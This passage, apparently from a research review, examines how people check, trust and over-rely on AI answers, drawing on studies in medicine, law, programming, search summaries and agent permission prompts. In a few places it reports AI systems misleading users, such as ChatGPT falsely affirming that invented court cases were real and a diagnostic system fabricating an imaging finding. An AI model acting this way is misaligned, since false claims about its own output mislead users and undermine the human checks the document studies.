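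*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) measured checking directly, using a browser extension to log the pages that 199 participants opened while answering six multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for three. Participants could click a button to search Google for the question or use any other source.

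Whether people checked depended mostly on who they were. Eighty-two people opened at least one ordinary web page for every one of the six questions, while 63 never opened any. People were no more likely to check elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They checked less if they trusted chatbots in general, and somewhat more if they thought a question was hard for a chatbot.

Most people who never looked elsewhere must have either had no doubts about the answer or not thought their doubts worth checking. One participant who had no doubts wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". The logs don't show who belonged to which group.

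The people who did look elsewhere often failed at the third step. Opening more web pages did not make them measurably more accurate, even when the chatbot was wrong. This may be partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions with misleading search results and took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common mistakes in those results. For example, one question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer is bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many pages say that elephants were first. Anyone who opened one of those pages would have thought it confirmed the chatbot's wrong answer.

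A web search would presumably help more when sources agree on the answer. But in experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), cited by Yazan and colleagues, searching online about false or misleading news articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate them as true.

Participants who tended to consult other AI tools scored higher, and Yazan and colleagues suggest a second AI as an alternative way to check. The evidence is weak, because participants did no better on the questions where they used other AI tools more than usual. People who use several AI tools may just be better at this kind of task. Participants familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" were also more likely to spot the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, though they did not check more often.

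The experiment also tested whether a friendly chatbot makes people less careful. Some participants had a chatbot that used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!", while the others had a neutral one. Friendliness had no measurable effect on checking, but it roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues suspect that people who found conflicting information sided with the friendly chatbot, which would be a failure to act on the result of the check. They conclude that friendliness makes people more likely to agree with errors in particular. But the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and only just missed statistical significance, so friendliness may make people agree more in general.

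Some participants also relied on the chatbot too little. People who thought a question was too hard for it were better at rejecting its wrong answers, but they rejected many of its right ones too.

People probably check much less in everyday life than they did in this experiment. Participants had a search button next to every answer, and they knew the extension was logging the pages they opened. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned they would have to install the extension, so those who stayed may not have been typical.

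### Medical questions

Yazan and colleagues report that in an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), people who could ask an AI medical questions checked other sources less often than people without one, and gave fewer right answers. Web searches made participants less likely to agree with the AI blindly and improved their accuracy, but not enough to match the group without AI. Since checking helped, the failure was in not checking, because people either had no doubts or didn't make the effort. However, the evidence on checking comes from participants' own reports.

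Bean and colleagues (2026) ran a larger randomised study in which 1,298 members of the public worked on ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as whether to call an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would. Blanchard and colleagues summarise the results.

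| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people using the models did no better than the control group. Unlike the experiments above, this study planted no errors, so any failures arose naturally.

But overtrust is unlikely to be the main explanation. The models could usually identify the condition when given the full scenario. People may have left out an important symptom, so the chatbot gave a reasonable answer to an incomplete description. Checking that answer against a medical website would not reveal the omission. Or the chatbot may have mentioned the right condition and the person failed to recognise it. This would be a failure of the third step, but it would lead to underreliance.

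These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. More medical knowledge alone would do little to improve the results in the first column of the table, since the 2024 models already identified a relevant condition in nearly 95% of cases.

### Evidence from everyday use

Participants in experiments work on someone else's questions and usually have little reason to care about the answers. Usage logs show what people do with their own questions.

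Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who agreed to share it. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, and 12,593 of these produced an AI summary, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. The rates in the table below come from The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*.

| | Searches with an AI summary | Searches without one |
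|---|---|---|
| User clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| User clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| User ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

More than 500 of the 900 people saw at least one summary that month, but one percent of the 12,593 searches is only about 126. Even if every click on a source or an ordinary result was an attempt to check the summary, people checked at most 9% of summaries this way.

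However, clicks are an imperfect measure of checking. Some people who click a source just want to read more, and some who doubt a summary check it by running another search instead. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, most participants looked elsewhere, but only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that people opened were pages the chatbot had linked to. The searches that produce summaries may also be ones that need less reading, such as simple factual questions, so the summaries may not account for the whole difference between the columns. The logs also don't show whether people who didn't click had no doubts or had doubts but made no effort to check.

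AI developers can see whether people question an answer within the conversation. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from a week in January 2026. Another Claude model classified each conversation by whether the user did things like check a fact or ask for the reasoning behind an answer.

About an eighth of the conversations produced an "artifact", such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. In these conversations users gave more instructions. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were less likely to evaluate what they got:

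- They were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.
- They were 3.7 points less likely to check facts.
- They were 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

One possible explanation is that people see less reason to doubt work that looks finished, which would be a failure of the first step. Anthropic also mentions more innocent explanations, such as that users can test a program by running it, or that accuracy may matter less for a page layout than for a legal analysis.

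These figures probably overstate how careful users are, because Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, which excludes everyone who took the first answer and stopped there. Within the sample, users who built on earlier answers were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not. Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation for this reason, but users who already have doubts may just be more likely to keep asking questions.

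A laboratory study by Liu and colleagues (2026), which Blanchard and colleagues describe, logged users' behaviour in more detail. The researchers planted plausible misinformation in an AI's responses while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. Participants who relied on the AI too much often didn't read the task properly and pasted in whole paragraphs. Some of them also hesitated over a false statement before accepting it. They doubted the answer, but then didn't look into the doubt, couldn't settle it, or used the answer anyway.

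Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about how they use generative AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability at the task reported more. This fits the idea that trust in AI prevents doubt. But the data are self-reported, and people can't report missing errors they never noticed. Workers who are confident in the AI may also give it easier tasks, which need less thought.

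### Is it a mistake to follow the AI?

It can be sensible to follow a usually reliable source without checking, so these results don't necessarily show that users are careless. Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational". The objection to the experiments is that the researchers took a habit that works well in ordinary life and tested it where they had made sure it would fail.

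Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments could not have known that hidden instructions would make the assistant wrong half the time. Suppose someone has asked chatbots a hundred questions and got 95 right answers. If they then get three right and three wrong answers in an experiment, the chatbots' record falls only to 98 out of 106, or 92%. That person could reasonably still trust the next answer.

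People may also accept most planted errors in an experiment yet suffer very little harm in practice. If people accept 80% of wrong answers, an AI that is wrong half the time misleads them on 40% of questions, but one that is wrong 2% of the time misleads them on only 1.6%. The film experiments are even further from normal use, because the AI in them was almost always wrong.

Checking everything would also take a lot of time. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of the messages in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. They also cite a study by Kaiser and colleagues (2025) in which people using ChatGPT visited fewer websites than people using Google but did the task just as well.

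Even Shaw and Nave's sabotaged assistant helped most of the groups that had it. The table below shows how many questions people got right with and without access to the assistant. The first study's 51% figure assumes equal numbers of questions with right and wrong advice. In the other two studies, each person answered only one question without the assistant.

| Group | Right without the assistant | Right with the assistant |
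|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per question | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Study 3, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Study 3, money and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

In four of the five groups, people scored five to seven points higher with an assistant that was wrong half the time, because they were wrong more than half the time on their own. People in the fifth group, who received money and feedback, could solve nearly two thirds of the puzzles unaided, so on average they had nothing to gain from the assistant.

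As the objection says, these experiments cannot show how often real users are misled, and many participants had good reason to follow the assistant. But advice to check answers depends on users noticing when the assistant is wrong, and the objection does not show that they would. In the first study, people followed the assistant only 13 points less often when it was wrong than when it was right, even though wrong answers to such puzzles can be easy to expose. For example, if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, which is not the total given in the puzzle. The effort of checking can hardly explain why people missed errors like this when they were paid for right answers.

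It is also unclear whether people would accept more or fewer errors in real life than in the experiments. When errors are rare, people have fewer chances to become suspicious, so they may catch a smaller share. But they may catch a larger share because real errors do not always match the mistake they were about to make anyway, and someone asking about their own job or town may know enough to see that an answer is wrong.

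Logs from everyday use show that people rarely click on the sources in AI summaries even when the questions are their own. This partly answers the objection, since infrequent checking is not limited to artificial experiments. But Pew counted clicks and Anthropic classified what users wrote, and neither graded the AI's answers, so it may have been quite reasonable not to check most of them. To find out how often users are misled, researchers would have to grade a sample of real answers and see what people did with the wrong ones.

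## Does professional expertise protect against overtrust?

Many people in Shaw and Nave's experiments accepted wrong answers to puzzles they could not have solved themselves. Professionals ought to do better in their own field, since they know enough to recognise a wrong answer. But they may still not suspect the answer or take the time to check it.

What professionals are checking also matters. A dermatologist judging a rash is working in her own field. An injury lawyer researching an aviation treaty is in a neighbouring one, and a doctor who has let a computer find polyps for years may have lost some of the skill that checking needs. All three have professional authority, but it is much weaker evidence that the lawyer or the second doctor can catch an error than that the dermatologist can.

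### Doctors who get wrong advice

An imaging study from before doctors used chatbots gives a clear estimate of how much experience protects against overtrust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. To build trust, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

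| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got over half of those mammograms wrong.

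Language models can also mislead doctors trained to use them. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

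The physicians with the altered recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians didn't have to look at the AI's advice, but about 70% in both groups did, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician.

The 14-point gap is an average over six cases, and both groups had correct advice on three of them. If the whole gap came from the other three, it was about 28 points per case. But part of it may be help that only the comparison group got, since that group had correct advice on those three cases too. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how many physicians gave up a diagnosis they would have reached alone.

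In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw cues about the recommendations' reliability scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, so training alone had evidently left room for improvement.

Specialists reject much of the bad advice they see. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each and did not correct GPT-4's mistakes in the advice. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation repeated it in 25–31% of the cases where it was wrong. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted about three quarters of the wrong answers they saw. The tasks differ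 too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large.

However, other radiologists in the same experiment saw a list of five possible diagnoses, and they gave GPT-4's wrong first choice in 63–80% of cases. The researchers randomly assigned people to the two formats, so a difference in expertise is unlikely to explain this. GPT-4 was wrong on only five cases in one format and seven in the other, so the particular cases may explain some of the difference. Still, it seems the way an AI presents a wrong answer can matter as much as the reader's qualifications.

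*Stuck on Suggestions (2026)* reports an automation bias rate of only about 7% among pathology experts, who judged whether a measurement from a tissue sample was above or below 25%. The 7% is the share of all 560 AI-supported assessments in which an expert gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. In most of those assessments this could not happen, because the AI was right or the expert already agreed with it. The experts changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, and in 38 of those cases their original answer had been correct.

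### Good advice that professionals reject

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, on 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering, the physicians saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that retrieves and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook, and could then change their own. CORA's errors were natural and fairly rare. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table below is calculated from the counts in the paper.

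| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Cases | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| **Total** | | 736 | 608 |

The physicians' relative AI reliance was 64% (110 of 171) and their relative self-reliance was 65% (31 of 48). For the lay people judging hotel reviews in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the figures were about 30% and 72%. The physicians were much readier to accept good advice, but no better at resisting bad advice. The comparison is loose because CORA was right 87.5% of the time and the hotel-review AI only half the time.

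The physicians missed 61 answers because they didn't follow correct advice and 17 because they followed wrong advice. They would have scored about five points higher by copying CORA every time. But counting answers treats all mistakes as equal, and a doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis may do more harm than one who sticks to a wrong one.

Whether the physicians kept their right answers depended heavily on how they judged the citations. Before deciding, they rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and they saw no support for it, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a passage supported it, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23. Checking the citations misled these physicians. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question.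 But the numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally, so the wrong answers with plausible citations may also have been to harder questions.

Accuracy improved by similar amounts at every level of experience in this study. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, however, AI suggestions about rare blood diseases helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. Novices may also be more likely to overtrust AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often.

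Professionals also turn down good advice when treating real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics staffed by clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. A language model checked their notes as they worked and showed a red alert if it rated something in them as wrong or harmful.

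An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated about 92% of the model's outputs safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of these decisions were not clinically justified.

This may partly explain why the trial found no clear benefit to patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of those whose clinical officer had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. It isn't clear why the officers ignored so much good advice. They may have distrusted it, been unable to judge it, or been too busy, as the median consultation lasted 11 minutes. Telling them to be more sceptical of AI would probably have made things worse.

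### Experts in a neighbouring field

*Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (Yang and Ma, 2026) discusses professionals who use AI to work just outside their expertise. Yang and Ma call this "professional domain drift". The professional has the authority and vocabulary to use an answer but cannot reliably evaluate it. For example, a tax lawyer might ask a chatbot to draft an employment contract. She can read every clause and her client will trust her, but she may not know that a court would refuse to enforce one of them.

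Yang and Ma divide a person's fields into strong, mixed and weak ones, and think drift happens in the mixed ones. A tax lawyer who asks about heart surgery knows she lacks expertise. An employment contract feels familiar enough that she may never notice what she doesn't know, so she would have neither the doubt that prompts a check nor the knowledge to carry it out.

The idea is plausible but has little direct evidence. Yang and Ma's own pilot tested a proposed warning system, described in a later section, and had no human participants. To support drift, they cite Dell'Acqua and colleagues' 2023 experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, as showing that AI increases failures near the boundary of the user's expertise.

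Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic business tasks and let some of the consultants use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, those who had it worked faster and produced better results. The researchers also designed a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, which required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes to advise a company. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right recommendation, compared with 60–70% of those with it.

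Consultants without AI could usually solve the problem, so a lack of expertise can't explain why those with AI did worse. The task was beyond GPT-4's ability, but some consultants followed its answers anyway. These experts relied too much on AI in their own field, as doctors did in the trials. Drift, by contrast, predicts that professionals accept more errors in a neighbouring field than in their own, and that they are less aware of the risk there than in a field they know nothing about.

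A cardiology trial suggests that AI can help professionals working just outside their specialty. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease, who would normally see a subspecialist. Two of the cardiologists assessed each patient, one with a Google system called AMIE and one without. Subspecialists who did not know which assessments had used AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assessments with it and 24.3% without it. They found important omissions in 17.8% with AMIE and 37.4% without it.

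The cardiologists also caught some of the system's fabrications. In one case, AMIE reported an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the imaging report, and withdrew it when the cardiologist asked. But the cardiologists could report only those they noticed, and O'Sullivan and colleagues did not count how many the cardiologists missed.

Having the original scans, heart tracings and reports to compare with AMIE's claims probably helped the cardiologists. A professional with only the AI's answer has much less to check it against, especially if the problem is an omission. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, watched six people with food-science experience check AI answers against a database of research findings. Some used their knowledge of the field to notice missing facts. But they had no way to notice the absence of a fact that they didn't know and the system hadn't retrieved.

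### Invented citations and insecure code

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers cited six invented cases. The judge's ruling describes a more gradual lapse than the simple failure to check that the case is usually used to illustrate. A passenger was suing an airline over an injury, and the dispute had moved to federal court, where it depended on an international treaty. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, had over 30 years of experience, but mainly in state courts. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT.

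Schwartz did try to check. He looked for one of the cases and couldn't find it, but supposed it was unpublished or hard to access, because it had not occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered that it was. His search had given him the right result, but he trusted the chatbot so much that he explained it away. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

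Other lawyers have since made the same mistake, and a public list, the AI Hallucination Cases Database, tracks these cases. It can't show how often lawyers miss invented citations, because it includes only the ones that somebody noticed and a court dealt with. Nobody records the ones that lawyers remove before filing.

Future lawyers do not seem to be learning to check AI output systematically. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 law students in India. While 81.6% knew that submitting invented cases could put them in contempt of court, 71.1% reported no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Students who had encountered invented citations several times rated how often they verify citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one.

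John and colleagues take this as a sign that students start checking after a bad experience with AI. The reverse is also possible, since students who check more will find more fakes. The survey relied on students' own reports and did not test whether they could recognise a wrong answer.

The other half of the study suggests that looking up citations won't be enough. In early 2026, the researchers gave three AI systems 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence score out of 10. Meta AI was wrong with confidence of at least 9 on 31.7% of the problems, Perplexity on 15.0% and ChatGPT on 6.7%. The instruction to answer as a senior judge may have inflated their confidence. All three were less accurate than usual on ten problems about recent changes in the law, scoring between 50% and 70%, and often applied the old rules. An old judgment may be real and easy to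 find in a legal database, so a lawyer would need to know that the law has changed to see that the judgment no longer applies.

Programmers may face a similar difficulty with security. Code can run without errors and still let an attacker in, and many competent programmers have little training in security. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues gave 47 people, many of them students, security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The assistant used an early OpenAI model, now far out of date, and the participants wrote code with its help rather than reviewing finished code. The experiment therefore doesn't show what share of defects an experienced reviewer would miss today.

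### Skills that fade

Bainbridge's warning that operators lose skills they no longer use also applies to experts who could once have caught an AI's errors. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that experienced doctors in Poland did without AI before and after their centres introduced such a system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

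If the AI caused the fall in detection, doctors who had got used to it were missing adenomas they would once have found. They would presumably also be worse at spotting one that the AI had failed to mark, though the study did not test this. But the study compared different patients at different times and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could have caused some or all of the fall.

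Other work has not settled whether AI erodes this skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a report on a trial of AI polyp detection, describes evidence on the question as scarce. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in later examinations than doctors who had trained without it. They studied only six doctors, using past records, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. AI could also help beginners while eroding the skill of experienced doctors, since a beginner may learn from it what an adenoma looks like, while an experienced doctor already knows and may stop looking as hard.

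## Is a user's check still worth having when the AI is usually right?

Checking can make answers worse as well as better, since a user who looks for mistakes will sometimes reject a correct answer. When the AI is more accurate, the user has fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers they could wrongly reject.

Suppose a user would otherwise accept every answer, and so would be right exactly as often as the AI. The effect of checking then depends on five quantities:

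- p is the AI's accuracy.
- d is the share of wrong answers that the user spots.
- r is the chance that the user gets the answer right after spotting an error.
- f is the share of right answers that the user wrongly rejects.
- g is the chance that the user still ends up right after such a rejection, for instance by looking the answer up and finding that the AI had it right.

The AI is wrong on a share 1 − p of the questions, and the user corrects d·r of those. It is right on a share p, and the user spoils f·(1 − g) of those. Checking therefore changes accuracy by

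(1 − p)·d·r − p·f·(1 − g)

The table below applies this to two imaginary users, with figures chosen only for illustration. The novice has d = 0.2, r = 0.5, f = 0.05 and g = 0.5. The expert has d = 0.7, r = 0.9, f = 0.02 and g = 0.9.

| AI's accuracy | Change if the novice checks | Change if the expert checks |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +1.25 points | +18.8 points |
| 80% | 0 | +12.4 points |
| 95% | −1.9 points | +3.0 points |
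| 99% | −2.4 points | +0.4 points |

If the AI is 95% accurate, 50 of every 1,000 answers are wrong. The novice spots 10 of these and corrects 5, but rejects about 48 of the 950 right answers and ends up wrong on about 24 of them. The expert corrects about 32 errors and replaces about 2 right answers with wrong ones.

Checking stops helping when the AI's accuracy reaches d·r / (d·r + f·(1 − g)), which is 80% for the novice and 99.7% for the expert. By the same calculation, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment could improve only on an AI less than about 76% accurate, but theirs was 87.5% accurate.

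### When a check is worth the effort

Even a check that improves accuracy may not be worth the time. With a 95%-accurate AI, the expert gains about one right answer for every 34 checked. If each check takes five minutes, that is nearly three hours of work per extra right answer. With a 99%-accurate AI, it is over 19 hours. That much checking could be well worth it for drug doses, but not for restaurant recommendations.

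Some mistakes also do more harm than others. With the 95%-accurate AI, the novice spoils nearly five right answers for each error they correct. Their checking may still be worthwhile if the error would have been a tenfold overdose and the spoiled answers lead only to a slightly weaker painkiller. To account for these differences in harm, one can multiply the first term of the formula by the harm of accepting a wrong answer and the second by the harm of ending up with a wrong answer after rejecting a right one.

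Novices can also do better by asking someone else about the answers they doubt. Suppose a novice takes every doubted answer to a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time. Then r and g are both 0.95, and checking the 95%-accurate AI raises accuracy by 0.7 points instead of lowering it by 1.9, even though the novice is no better at spotting errors.

Users can also gain by checking only where the AI is weak, because p is the AI's accuracy on the answers they actually check. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' study did not manage this, as they were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. A later section covers systems that try to choose when the user should check.

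### Why people miss rare errors

The table assumes that users spot the same share of errors however accurate the AI is, but they probably spot a smaller share when errors are rare. The best evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in radiologists and airport screeners.

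One explanation is that people demand more evidence before reporting something they rarely see. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before saying they had found one (their criterion became stricter by 1.80 standard deviations), but their ability to tell a target from everything else (their sensitivity) did not measurably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, so the true effect may be weaker.

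If users treat AI answers the same way, they will reject fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so d and f will both fall. Suppose both imaginary users become less willing to reject answers by the same amount, with no change in their sensitivity. The expert's d might fall from 0.70 to 0.51 and f from 0.02 to 0.005, which would shrink the gain from checking a 95%-accurate AI from 3.0 points to 2.2. The novice's d would fall from 0.20 to 0.09 and f from 0.05 to 0.016, which would shrink the loss from 1.9 points to 0.5.

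Becoming less suspicious of a reliable AI is partly sensible. But it is dangerous in work where missing an error is far worse than raising a false alarm, and the lost suspicion is hard to restore. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also produced more false alarms.

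People may also miss rare errors because they are bored. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in half of the displays for some people and in a tenth for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether people had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when the T was rare. If this is right, shorter sessions might help more than reminders that errors exist. But people reported their own mind wandering, and something else, such as fatigue, may have caused both the wandering and the misses.

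It's unclear how far these results carry over to chatbots, since reading an argument is not much like looking for a letter. The shift in criterion was also larger when people were told after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because they kept learning that nothing was there. Chatbot users seldom get feedback that quickly, so the effect on them may be smaller.

### Do people and AI do better together?

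Experiments that measure people alone, AI alone and the two together show whether human judgement improves on the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly on AI systems older than today's chatbots. In over 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

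On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In the latter case, people would on average have done better to accept every AI answer.

One set of experiments in the review used the same design for different tasks. The AI was 73% accurate on both tasks described below.

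| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was wrong 27% of the time on the bird task. People raised accuracy by 17 points, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. On the hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI, which would give them a high d and a low f in the formula.

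Chatbots have not obviously changed this. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (by 0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have missed or misread studies, and people audited only 30 papers at each stage.

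People may do badly in these experiments because they have no chance to learn when the AI goes wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. The typical study had a single session, no practice and about 30 trials. When people saw AI explanations but got no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. When people got feedback as well as explanations, the combination did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range includes zero.

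This is a reasonable objection to dismissing human checks, but the evidence for it is tentative. None of the studies ran an experiment comparing feedback with no feedback, so those that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Feedback also teaches people about the AI's errors only if it makes some, and someone using a 99%-accurate AI would see about one error per hundred answers.

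Giving people and AI different parts of a task may work better than having people review everything. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in studies with some division of labour, though those studies may also have differed in other ways.

### More output than people can read

All these experiments gave people time to look at each answer. At work, AI can produce more than anyone has time to check. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people short of time or attention may default to accepting output without checking it.

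*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, about 90% of them labelled as AI-authored, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

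Human reviewers were handling more pull requests than before. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. On that scale, the number with a written human comment rose from roughly 39 to 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from roughly 11 to 99. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment.

Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many of the skipped reviews would have found nothing. But these measures are coarse and would miss a security hole that nobody had found yet. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so other companies may have had different results.

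Approving an AI agent's actions can become a habit as well. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The 97% doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most commands are probably safe.

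To see whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor show one clearly dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers during a coding session. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 requests. This would be consistent with people no longer looking for rare errors, though the testers who got through 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own code.

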